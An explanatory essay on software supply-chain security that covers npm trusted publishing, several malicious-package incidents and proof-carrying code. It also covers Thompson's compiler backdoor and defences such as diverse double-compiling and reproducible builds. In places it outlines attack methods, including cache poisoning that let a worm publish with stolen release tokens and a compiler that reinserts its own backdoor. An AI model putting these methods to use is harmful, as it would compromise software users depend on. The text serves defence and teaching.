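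Trusted publishing, which GitHub (2025) introduced for npm in July 2025, lets maintainers publish packages without a stored token. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow (a file of instructions for an automated job) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

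Trusted publishing from a public repository also produces a provenance attestation, a signed record of who built the package, on which system, and from which repository, commit, branch (a separate line of development) and workflow. Sigstore, a public log, keeps a permanent copy. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework, defines the attestation's format and grades how well the build was protected.

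The npm package codexui-android, a remote interface for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had more than 29,000 weekly downloads. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports that about a month after the first release, the publisher added code to the package that stole users' Codex login tokens, including one that did not expire. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean. If users had required an attestation that the package was built from the public repository, the publisher would have had to put the malicious code there, or at least a build step that brought it in. The same requirement would have made event-stream's hidden dependency easier to find.

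A missing provenance attestation can be a warning. StepSecurity points out that when attackers compromised axios, a popular library for web requests, in March 2026, the malicious release lacked the attestation that users could expect.

The system also depends on npm identifying the right repository. In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed that npm had checked only the repository's name, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository or an account, the old name could become available. Anyone could then register it, add a workflow with the expected filename and publish the package with a valid attestation. Bloom demonstrated this on its own package and found more than 1,500 others exposed.

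GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and already included it in its identity statements, but npm did not compare the numbers. In April, GitHub (2026) had warned that recycled names posed the same danger when workflows log in to cloud services. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The fix ties a configuration to the repository's permanent number at the first successful release. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw before the fix.

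### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 1 June 2026, someone with access to a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub account published more than 30 infected packages through trusted publishing. Red Hat had protected the main branch, so the attacker created temporary branches, added a workflow with the expected filename and then deleted the branches, one of them after about a second. npm accepted the releases because it did not check which branch they came from. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) infers that the project had not turned on the optional setting that restricts which branches can publish. The attestations correctly recorded the odd branch names, so a consumer who checked them could have refused the packages.

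Checking provenance attestations would not have helped against ChainDrop. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers pushed the malicious files for keyv straight to the main branch and immediately released a new version. The attestation named the correct repository, branch and workflow, but StepSecurity notes that provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized."

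*Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how an attacker published malicious TanStack packages without needing a maintainer's account. A proposed change from outside the project triggered an automated job, which let the attacker plant files in a cache that the release job later reused. The planted code then read the release job's identity token from memory and used it to publish. StepSecurity called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Rebuilding the packages elsewhere from the recorded commit, without the cache, should have exposed a difference from the published versions. Rebuilding keyv the same way would have reproduced the malware, because the malware was in the commit.

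Staged publishing puts a human back into the process by having npm hold a release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat releases. npm has made it the default for trusted-publishing configurations created after 3 September 2026, though maintainers can still allow direct publishing. It protects a maintainer whose account someone else is using, but it would not have stopped right9ctrl or Jia Tan, who would have approved their own releases.

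### Which property would have excluded the harm

Requiring memory safety would not have stopped any of these attacks. JavaScript code normally cannot write to arbitrary memory addresses, so flatmap-stream would have satisfied the policy that rules out the XZ backdoor. Flatmap-stream and the later worms did their harm with ordinary operations such as reading files and sending messages.

A suitable policy would therefore restrict those operations. Let *E*(*P*) be the set of operations through which package *P* can affect or read anything outside itself, on any input, during installation or afterwards. Let *L* be the set that the consumer allows. The policy is

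*E*(*P*) ⊆ *L*.

For flatmap-stream, *L* could contain only receiving data and returning the result. The malicious version read the description of the surrounding program, ran decrypted text as code and changed a file, so it could not have come with a valid proof. Encryption would not have helped the attacker, because the proof would have needed to cover every key, including Copay's. Most libraries could follow a simpler rule against running data as code.

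The policy must also stop a package from altering other packages while the program runs. The third stage of the attack replaced the function that Copay used to retrieve private keys. JavaScript allows this, so the malicious code received the keys when the wallet retrieved them.

A thief with every token belonging to keyv's maintainer still could not pass such a check, because the worm does not stay within *L*, the list of permissions. But the consumer has to control *L*. If each release brought its own list, the thief could publish the worm with a list that allows network access. A safer rule is to keep the old list when a new version arrives and to ask a person before extending it, which few updates to a date parser would require.

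A sandbox could enforce the same list without a proof if it also covered installation. Tensorlake's product isolates AI-generated code, but its infected package ran on the developer's machine during installation, outside that isolation.

The list works less well for packages that need broad access. flat-cache, one of the packages ChainDrop attacked, saves data to disk, and the consumer can limit it to one directory. But real coding assistants, which some of the SANDWORM_MODE packages imitated, need the user's project files and the network. codexui-android needed the Codex login token and a connection to OpenAI, so a ban on reading credentials would also have broken the legitimate version.

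For such a package the policy has to say where a secret may go. Let out_*d*(*x*, *k*) be everything that the package sends to destination *d*, where *k* is the login token and *x* stands for all its other inputs, including OpenAI's replies. The requirement is that

out_*d*(*x*, *k*) = out_*d*(*x*, *k*′)

for every *x*, every pair of tokens *k* and *k*′, and every destination *d* other than OpenAI. What the package sends elsewhere then reveals nothing about the token, except perhaps through the timing of the messages. The honest version of codexui-android could satisfy this policy, while the malicious one, which sent the token to the attacker's server, could not.

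Even this would not be enough for a tool that publishes packages. It has to send the user's token to npm, and npm is also where the worms sent their infected releases. The policy would have to specify what the tool may publish, for instance only the files the user selected, unchanged.

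## The first proof-carrying code: packet filters in 1996

The npm registry can record who built a package and from which files, but it does not require a proof of what the code will do. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) showed how an operating system's kernel could accept machine code from anyone, as long as a proof of its safety came with it. The programs in the paper were a few dozen instructions long. The paper won a Best Paper Award at that year's USENIX symposium on operating systems.

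They tried the method on packet filters. A network carries data in small units called packets, and the kernel receives every packet that reaches the machine. A program that monitors the network may need only a few of them. If the kernel passed every packet to the program, the processor would have to switch between the kernel and the program each time, mostly for packets that the program then discards. So the program gives the kernel a short routine, the packet filter, which the kernel runs on each packet to check whether the program needs it.

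A routine that runs inside the kernel can normally read and change all of the kernel's memory, and whoever wrote the filter may be hostile or careless. Here the kernel is the code consumer, and the program that supplies the filter is the code producer.

The usual solution at the time was an interpreter inside the kernel that carried out the filter's instructions one by one and checked each memory access before allowing it. Those checks slowed the processing of every packet. Necula and Lee wanted to run the filter directly on the processor without added checks, which is safe only if somebody has shown beforehand that no check could fail.

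### The safety policy

The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy with three parts. The precondition states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code, for instance that a certain register (one of the processor's few built-in storage cells) holds the packet's address. The verification-condition generator turns any program into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. The third part lists the axioms and inference rules that a proof of that formula may use. The policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the code returns.

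To define "safe" exactly, Necula and Lee described the DEC Alpha processor as an abstract machine, a set of mathematical rules for how each instruction changes the registers and memory. Unlike the real chip, this machine reads from an address *a* only if the condition rd(*a*) holds, and writes there only if wr(*a*) holds. The policy determines which addresses satisfy these conditions. If a condition fails, no rule gives a next state, and the machine is stuck.

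A program is safe if it never gets stuck on a failed check. The real Alpha processor doesn't make these checks, but if a proof shows that they would all succeed, the program behaves the same without them.

Their worked example is a table that the kernel keeps, with one entry for each user process. An entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. The process may read both words of its own entry. It may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may never change the tag. To use its entry, the process installs code in the kernel, and the kernel calls that code with the entry's address in register r0. The precondition is

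r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0 ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(*m*, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)).

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". ⊕ is the processor's 64-bit addition, which wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, and ⊖ is the matching subtraction. *m* stands for the contents of the whole memory, and sel(*m*, *a*) for the word at address *a*.

From left to right, the formula guarantees that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, that the code may read the tag at that address, that it may read the data word eight bytes after it, and that it may write the data word if the tag is not zero. The formula grants no access to any other address, so the code may not touch another process's entry.

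### From seven instructions to one formula

Necula and Lee's example program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it.

| | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | Put the address of the data word in r1 |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | Load the data word into r0 |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | Load the tag into r2 |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | Add 1 to the value in r0 |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | If the tag is 0, jump to instruction 7 |
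| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | Write r0 back to the data word |
| 7 | L1: RET | Return to the kernel |

The program is deliberately awkward. It loads and increments the data word before testing the tag, because that order suits the Alpha's timing. It also overwrites r0, which held the entry's address, and then reaches the entry through r1. Necula and Lee wanted to show that such hand optimisation does not prevent a proof.

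The generator works backwards from the last instruction. It takes the condition that must hold after each instruction and computes the condition that must hold before it. Let *C*ᵢ be the condition before instruction *i*. The example's postcondition is "true", which always holds, so *C*₇ = true.

Instruction 6 stores a value at the address in r1. A store requires a writable address:

*C*₆ = wr(r1).

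In general, the rule for a store also updates any mention of memory in the later condition, but here there is none.

After instruction 5 the program can continue in two ways. If r2 is 0, it jumps to instruction 7 and *C*₇ must hold. If r2 is not 0, it goes on to instruction 6 and *C*₆ must hold. Since *C*₇ demands nothing, what remains is

*C*₅ = (r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)).

Instruction 4 puts r0 ⊕ 1 into r0. For an addition, the generator copies the later condition and replaces every occurrence of the changed register with the sum. *C*₅ does not mention r0, so *C*₄ is the same as *C*₅.

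Instruction 3 loads r2 from the address r1 ⊖ 8. A load requires a readable address, and in the later condition the loaded word takes the place of the register:

*C*₃ = rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(*m*, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)).

Instruction 2 is also a load and adds the requirement rd(r0 ⊕ 8). Instruction 1 puts r0 ⊕ 8 into r1, so every r1 becomes r0 ⊕ 8:

*C*₁ = rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(*m*, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)).

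The verification condition for the whole program, which Necula and Lee call the safety predicate, states that the precondition always guarantees *C*₁:

∀r0 ∀*m* (precondition ⇒ *C*₁),

where ∀ means "for every". No instructions are left in this formula, and r1 and r2 have disappeared. It is a statement about one number and the contents of memory, and it covers every possible input.

### The proof and the safety theorem

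To prove the formula, we assume the precondition and derive the three parts of *C*₁. The precondition already contains rd(r0 ⊕ 8).

Proving rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) requires showing that r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0. On a machine, adding 8 to a number and subtracting it again gives back the same number only if that number fits into a register. If *e* were 2⁶⁴ + 3, then *e* ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 would be 3. The policy's arithmetic rule therefore allows the step from *e* ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 to *e* only after a proof that *e* mod 2⁶⁴ = *e*. The precondition includes both r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0 and rd(r0), so r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0 and rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) holds.

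For the remaining part, suppose that sel(*m*, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0. By the same equation, sel(*m*, r0) ≠ 0, so the tag is not zero. The precondition guarantees that wr(r0 ⊕ 8) holds in this case, which completes the proof. Necula and Lee's software found this proof automatically.

Their safety theorem states what such a proof guarantees. Suppose a program's safety predicate has a proof under the policy's rules, and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. Then every state it can reach on the abstract machine either has a next state or is at a return instruction and satisfies the postcondition. The program therefore never gets stuck at a forbidden read or write. Necula and Lee proved the theorem once for all programs, in a separate technical report.

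The theorem does not guarantee that the program finishes. A program that loops forever always has a next state, so it counts as safe. The policy for packet filters ensures that they finish by banning backward jumps, so a filter of 28 instructions stops after at most 28 steps. Endless loops were a real concern for larger kernel extensions. At the same symposium, Seltzer, Endo and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Dealing With Disaster* that memory protection and safe languages do not keep an extension from hoarding the machine's resources.

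### Proof checking as type checking

Compilers check types, confirming, for example, that a function written for numbers never receives text. The Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, is a notation for logics that turns proof checking into type checking. Each logical statement becomes a type, and a proof of the statement becomes an object of that type. The rule that derives *Q* from *P* ⇒ *Q* and *P* becomes a function that takes proofs of *P* ⇒ *Q* and *P* and returns a proof of *Q*. If a forger supplies a proof of another statement *R* in place of the proof of *P*, the types do not match and the checker rejects the file.

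Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and they argued that any programmer who distrusted it could easily write another. Theirs checked the proof for the table example in 1.4 milliseconds. The kernel received a 340-byte file, of which 45 bytes were the code section, 120 were the proof and the rest were a table that the checker needs to read the proof.

The checker also works for other policies. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula used the same checker for packet filters and for additions to the support code of an ML compiler, changing only the list of rules.

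### What happens if someone alters the file

The kernel itself computes the safety predicate from the code it has received, then checks whether the enclosed proof proves exactly that predicate. An attacker who intercepts the file can change the code, the proof or both.

If she deletes instruction 5, the program writes the data word whatever the tag is. The last part of *C*₁ then becomes wr(r0 ⊕ 8), without the condition about the tag. The old proof is for a different formula, so the kernel rejects the file. She can't prove the new formula either, because the precondition does not grant write access when the tag is zero.

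If she alters only the proof, it either breaks a rule or proves the wrong formula. If she replaces both code and proof and the checker accepts them, the new program obeys the policy too.

She can also change the code without changing the formula. Suppose she edits instruction 4 to add 100 to the data word instead of 1. That step has no r0 for the generator to replace, so the safety predicate stays the same and the old proof is still valid. Necula and Lee write that any alteration is "either detected or harmless". By "harmless" they mean that the code still obeys the published policy, which is true here even though the data word is now wrong by 99.

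### Four packet filters

For the main experiment, Necula and Lee copied the safety rules of the BSD Packet Filter, or BPF, a widely used interpreter. A filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward. It must not modify the registers that the kernel needs. The kernel supplies the packet's address in r1, its length in r2 and the scratch area's address in r3. The precondition also requires that the packet be at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network, and not overlap the scratch area.

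They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, in which each line stands for one machine instruction.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets (the standard internet format) | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP and ARP packets exchanged between two networks (ARP finds hardware addresses) | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
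| 4 | TCP packets for one port (TCP carries connections, and the port identifies the service) | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Checking needed between 5.5 and 24.6 kilobytes of working memory. The proofs were about three times as large as the code.

Filter 4 is the hardest to check by eye, because it computes an address from the packet's own contents. The position of the port number depends on the length of the IP header, which is stored in the packet in units of four bytes. The filter extracts this length from a single 64-bit load with one shift and one mask, an optimization that compilers seldom make. The field can hold values up to 15, so a header can be up to 60 bytes long and the port number can start 76 bytes into the packet, but the precondition guarantees only 64 bytes. The sender chooses the value, so a filter that used it unchecked could read past the end of the packet. No safety proof exists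 for such a filter, so the programmer has to rule out the unsafe positions first, for example by comparing them with the packet length in r2.

Necula and Lee called their own proof-search program "admittedly a toy". It took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a filter, thousands of times longer than checking one. When it couldn't complete a proof, the programmer had to add a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. The program stored these facts for reuse, and by the time of publication it could handle most practical packet filters without help.

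The consumer must judge each new axiom before adding it to the policy, because a false one could allow unsafe programs to be proved safe. Necula admitted in 1997 that he and Lee had chosen their arithmetic rules “a bit haphazardly”, adding more as needed.

### Speed compared with the alternatives

Necula and Lee ran the filters on a 175 MHz Alpha, using 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon, and compared them with equivalent filters for BPF and two other systems. They ran the tests outside a live kernel, with the BPF interpreter compiled as an ordinary library, so the results measure how long the filters take, not how much faster a whole system would become.

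BPF filters were about ten times slower. The safety checks account for only part of this difference, because an interpreter also has to decode each instruction, and the competing code was hand-tuned for the Alpha. *Comparison of OS Extension Technologies*, a study from the same period, describes interpreted packet filters as performing close to compiled code, but Necula and Lee's figure comes from directly measuring equivalent filters on the same traffic. Other researchers were already replacing the interpreter with a compiler inside the kernel. This removes the decoding but takes time at the start and adds a complicated program to the trusted computing base.

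A comparison with software fault isolation shows more clearly how much time the checks alone take. In this technique, a tool inserts instructions into the machine code to keep each memory access inside a permitted region. Necula and Lee applied it to their own assembly filters, and the original filters, which carried proofs instead of the added checks, ran about 25% faster. The comparison slightly favours fault isolation, which had an easier rule to enforce. Each packet sat in a block of 2,048 bytes, and the filter could read the whole block. If it read past the end of a short packet, it got whatever else was in the block, whereas BPF would have stopped the filter and rejected the packet.

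The two techniques can also work together. Necula and Lee proved that the rewritten filters were safe under this looser rule, and the same checker accepted the proofs. A proof can thus certify that a program contains the run-time checks it needs.

The third competitor was Modula-3, a programming language whose compiler prevents illegal memory accesses. An experimental operating system called SPIN accepted kernel extensions only if they were written in the safe part of this language and compiled by a trusted compiler. According to Necula, the filters with proofs were about twice as fast as those in Modula-3. A Modula-3 programmer cannot tell the compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiled filter keeps checking for the end of the packet. In proof-carrying code, the precondition includes this minimum length, and the proof can rely on it. Java's portable code has similar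 limits. Its types cannot express the rule about the tag and the data word, and it checks array bounds while the program runs.

Proof checking takes longer at the start than any of these methods, but the filter then runs faster on each packet. If checking takes time *c* and the filter saves time *s* per packet, the kernel makes up the checking time after *c*/*s* packets. For Filter 4, this took 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The recorded network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took roughly 1, 11 and 28 seconds.

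The savings were small in absolute terms. Dividing the 1.71 milliseconds of checking by 1,200 packets gives a saving of about 1.4 microseconds per packet over BPF. At 1,000 packets a second, one filter would save 0.14% of the processor's time compared with BPF and about 0.006% compared with fault isolation. A kernel with many filters or much heavier traffic would save more, but few administrators in 1996 would have noticed the difference from a single filter.

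BPF outlasted its competitors. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that BPF's descendant in Linux now runs large programs for storage, networking and scheduling, and that a verifier in the kernel checks them.

### Loops and the size of proofs

The backwards computation works because the packet filters contain no loops. With a loop, the generator would never finish, because the condition at the start of the loop body depends on the condition at the end, which depends in turn on the condition at the start.

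The remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the start of the loop. For a routine that adds up the words of a packet, using a counter to track its position, a useful invariant might be that the counter is a nonnegative multiple of 8. The producer must prove that the invariant holds when execution first reaches the loop and that each pass through the loop preserves it. The invariant must also be strong enough to show that each read in the loop is safe. The consumer does not have to trust the invariant, because a false one makes at least one of these proofs impossible.

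Necula and Lee tried this on a routine that computes the checksum of an IP header, a number that reveals transmission errors. The routine has 39 instructions, eight of them in its main loop, and it ran twice as fast as the standard version in the kernel of the time. The file was 1,610 bytes long and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Their software could not find loop invariants, so Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand. They regarded this limitation as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for ordinary programs.

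No method can find every proof. If the producer cannot prove that an access is safe, she can insert a check before it and prove that the altered program is safe, though it will run somewhat slower. Necula and Lee did not need such checks in their experiments. They hoped that compilers would eventually produce the proofs, and had built a small compiler that did.

Branches create a different problem, because the condition before a branch contains the conditions of both paths. If the paths meet again, the condition for the code after the meeting point appears twice. After 20 such branches in a row, the condition for the last stretch of code can appear 2²⁰ times, or more than a million. Necula and Lee acknowledged that proofs could grow exponentially with the length of the program, although this had not happened in their examples. Invariants help here too, because an invariant at the meeting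 point cuts the program into separate pieces, each with its own short condition.

The proof notation wasted space too. In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula explains that an LF proof repeats the same formulas many times. He replaced the repeated parts with placeholders, which the checker filled in from the formula being proved. This made the files smaller and the checking faster, but the checker more complicated.

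### Why Necula and Lee rank a proof above a signature

A kernel could instead accept any filter signed by a trusted compiler. Necula and Lee expected signatures to be faster to check than proofs and much faster to produce, but they still preferred proofs because a signature shows only where the code came from. Necula added in 1997 that signatures depend on "personal authority". Jia Tan's signed XZ archives later exposed this weakness.

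This argument is sound for the properties in the policy, but a proof does not show that the program is the one the producer sent. An attacker who controls the connection between producer and kernel could replace Filter 1 with a filter that rejects every packet, which takes only a couple of instructions and is trivial to prove safe. The attacker could also send an old version with a known fault, because its proof is still valid. A signature over the file and its version number would expose both substitutions. Necula's textbook chapter accordingly presents proofs as a complement to signatures, which can confirm who wrote the code and that it is current.

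The guarantee also depends on the consumer's own software. Appel (2001) pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that it fails if the verification-condition generator, the axioms or the checker has a bug. A mistake in the generator makes everyone prove the wrong formula. The five-page checker was only part of the trusted computing base, and in a later commercial system the generator alone had 23,000 lines of C.

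Appel proposed doing without a generator. The producer would have to prove safety directly from a description of the processor and the basic axioms of mathematics. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) used this approach to reduce the trusted code to under 2,700 lines, but the proofs had to be much more elaborate. Klein and Nanz, with colleagues in Munich, kept the generator and used a computer to check a proof that it was sound.

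Most of what remained in Appel's system was specification. The definition of a safe program took 1,865 lines, of which 1,465 described the processor's instructions. The specification must be correct too, because “an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem,” as Appel and colleagues put it.

The formula in Necula and Lee's own policy allows slightly more than its description in words. According to the description, a filter may read only the packet and the scratch area. The formula lets it read the 8-byte word at any position that is a multiple of 8 and less than the packet's length. For a packet of 65 bytes, this includes the word at position 64, seven of whose eight bytes lie beyond the packet. A filter that read those seven bytes would still have a valid proof, though the read would do no harm if the kernel left some space after each packet.

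The abstract machine also leaves out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts, so a program could satisfy the policy and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run.

### Obeying a policy and serving a purpose

The postcondition for the packet filters was "true", as in the table example, so the proof did not restrict the filter's answer, which is the only thing users want from it. Suppose a company uses a filter to pass suspicious traffic to a security monitor, and the filter's author has made it drop every packet from an attacker's address. The monitor never sees those packets, but the proof is still valid and the kernel is safe, because the filter reads only the packet, writes nothing and stops after a few steps.

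Necula and Lee's method can exclude this if the policy asks for more. Let *w* be the 16-bit field that gives the packet's type, let *v* be the value for IP, and suppose that a filter accepts a packet by returning 1 in r0. A postcondition for Filter 1 would be

r0 = 1 ⇔ *w* = *v*,

where ⇔ means "if and only if". The generator would start from this formula instead of "true", and a filter that secretly dropped some IP packets could not have a proof.

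The kernel's designer cannot write that postcondition, because each application needs different packets. The application's developer can, but if she also wrote the filter, the proof mainly protects her from her own mistakes. If she writes the postcondition herself but gets the filter from someone else, the proof protects her from sabotage. The kernel and the application are then both code consumers, with different policies because a bad filter can harm them in different ways.

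The postcondition for Filter 1 is shorter than the program, but to write one for a program that detects intrusions, somebody would have to define an intrusion in logic.

Some policies fall between memory safety and full correctness, restricting what a program does as it runs but not what answer it produces. Necula's textbook chapter gives the example of a host that lets visiting code read local files and send data over the network, but not send anything after it has read a file. The generator adds an imaginary register that records each read and send, and every call to the send function requires a proof that no read came before it.

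A rule like this would stop a package that reads a password file and then sends its contents to a stranger. It would also stop a backup program, which has to read files before it can send them. Necula calls the rule conservative because it does not track which data the program sends and so forbids all sending after a read.

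## Thompson's compiler backdoor and compilers that prove their output

Necula and Lee wrote their packet filters by hand in assembly language. Compilers produce almost all other machine code, and a corrupted compiler can add code to a program that its author never wrote. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His C compiler would let him log in to a Unix machine as any user, although neither the compiler's source code nor the login program's contained anything suspicious.

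### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible, because the text to be printed has to include the instruction that prints it. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as in this English version:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys that line writes the same line again. Self-reproducing programs have two features that Thompson needed: another program can easily generate them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

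His next stage concerned information that exists in a compiler but not in its source. The C compiler is itself a C program. Suppose a programmer wants it to accept \v for the vertical tab, a character with the code 11. The existing compiler rejects \v, so she writes 11 into the compiler's source as the value of \v and compiles it. The new compiler turns \v into 11. She can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, so that no source file contains the number and each later compiler gets it from the one that compiled it.

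In the third stage, Thompson made the compiler recognise the source of the login program and compile it so that it accepted either the correct password or one that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it, using the self-copying method of the first stage. He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source. Whenever someone rebuilt the compiler from the clean source, the installed compiler inserted both changes into the new binary.

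Thompson's backdoor has to recognise the compiler's source after other people have edited it. A pattern that matches a few stable lines may work for years, but a thorough rewrite would break it. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, published the original code in 2023, after Thompson sent it to him.

Criminals have used simpler attacks of the same kind. The Induc virus of 2009 altered a library that came with the Delphi compiler, so every program built on an infected machine carried the virus to other developers. In 2015 an altered copy of Apple's development tool Xcode added hidden code to iPhone apps, including a version of WeChat.

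### An earlier warning about Multics

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was Karger and Schell's (1974) *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, a review of Multics, an early operating system that many people could use at once. Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the machine code is invisible to anyone who reads the source, but disappears when someone recompiles the program. A trap door in the compiler would let the one in the machine code "survive even a complete recompilation of the entire system." Multics was exposed to this because most of its innermost part was written in PL/I, a high-level language.

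The compiler trap door took up only a few lines of the report, according to the history site Multicians. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered their demonstration of subversion by malicious software much more important than any individual flaw they had found.

### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler devised diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack, and developed it at length in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

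Let *c*(*s*) be the file that compiler *c* produces from source *s*. Suppose *c* is the suspect compiler and *s* is its own source. An obvious check is to rebuild the compiler and confirm that

*c*(*s*) = *c*.

Thompson's compiler passes this check, because it reproduces itself, backdoor included. Wheeler's test adds a second compiler, *t*, that accepts the same language:

1. Compile *s* with *t*. Call the result *d* = *t*(*s*).
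2. Compile *s* again, this time with *d*. Call the result *e* = *d*(*s*).
3. Compare *e* with *c*, bit by bit.

The files *d* and *c* will usually differ greatly, because *t* generates different machine instructions than *c* does. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they carry out the same algorithm and produce the same output from the same input. So *d*(*s*) = *c*(*s*), and therefore *e* = *c*.

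Suppose *c* contains Thompson's backdoor. *e* came only from *s* and *t*, so unless *t* contributed the backdoor, *e* is clean and differs from *c*. A match therefore means either that *c* corresponds to its source, or that *t* put code in *d* that made *d* insert exactly the same malicious bits into *e*.

The second compiler only has to translate *s* correctly, without adding anything that reproduces the corruption in *c*. It may still contain a backdoor aimed at some other program. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, without knowing which second compiler the tester will choose. The tester can also repeat the test with several compilers, including one older than *c*.

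A mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match. In Wheeler's early trials with the small compiler TCC, ordinary bugs caused mismatches. He later got matching results for GCC, the main free C compiler, using an Intel compiler as the second one.

The test shows that a compiler corresponds to its source, but it doesn't detect malicious code in that source. Jia Tan put the altered build script in the release archive, so two uncompromised compilers would both have produced a backdoored library from it.

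### Reproducible builds and very small seeds

Bit-by-bit comparison requires reproducible builds, as did Malka's proposed check for XZ. Builds of the same source often differ because tools record trivial details, such as the date, the name of the build directory or the order in which the disk listed the files. Developers remove these causes one by one, for instance by having tools take the date from a setting instead of the clock.

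Reproducible builds let several people compile a program on separate machines and compare the results. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders on the company's build machine swapped a source file while the build was running. A rebuild elsewhere would have exposed the swap. Reproducibility alone does not expose Thompson's attack, though, because people who all use the same corrupted compiler get identical corrupted files.

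Large collections of software are now mostly reproducible. Malka and two colleagues rebuilt over 700,000 packages from snapshots of the Nix package collection taken between 2017 and 2023. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% of the packages came out identical, and the share rose over time. Since 2023 the Go compiler has been reproducible even when people build it with different earlier versions of Go, so an ordinary rebuild resembles part of Wheeler's test.

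Another approach is to build a compiler without relying on an existing large one. Developers in the Bootstrappable Builds project start from hex0, a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. The version for ordinary PCs is 357 bytes long. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the bytes they stand for. The developers use it to build a slightly more convenient translator, then an assembler, then a minimal C compiler, then TCC, then an old version of GCC and finally a current one. In 2023 the developers of the Linux distribution GNU Guix announced that the builds of their more than 22,000 packages now traced back to hex0.

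The Guix build still ran on an existing Linux kernel, and a prebuilt interpreter for the Guile language controlled the build. Other developers have written a tiny kernel for the first steps to reduce that dependence. The seed is easy to read, but the source code of the later compilers runs to millions of lines. A backdoor written openly into that source would survive the whole process.

### Touchstone, a compiler that supplies proofs

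Wheeler's test and the small seeds are ways to establish that a compiler can be trusted. Necula and Lee tried to make that trust unnecessary with a certifying compiler, which outputs a proof or annotations with each translated program for a consumer to check. If a faulty or malicious compiler produces unsafe code, the code fails the check. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) presented Touchstone, which translated a safe subset of C into optimised machine code for the Alpha processor.

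Touchstone reused the verification-condition generator and proof checker from the packet-filter experiment. The compiler supplied the loop invariants that Necula and Lee had written by hand, and a separate program searched for the proof. Neither the compiler nor the proof-search program was part of the trusted computing base.

One of their examples adds up the elements of an array. Let *a* be the array's address, *n* its number of elements and *i* the loop counter. Each element takes four bytes, so the loop reads the address *a* + 4*i*. In Touchstone's language every array access normally needs a run-time check that 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The loop already stops when *i* reaches *n*, so the compiler removed the extra check. It also noticed that *i* starts at 0 and only grows, and attached the invariant *i* ≥ 0. The proof then had to establish, for an array of *n* integers at address *a*,

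(*i* ≥ 0 ∧ *i* < *n*) ⇒ reading *a* + 4*i* is safe.

It also had to show that adding 1 to *i* preserves the invariant. If the compiler had removed a necessary check, no proof would have existed.

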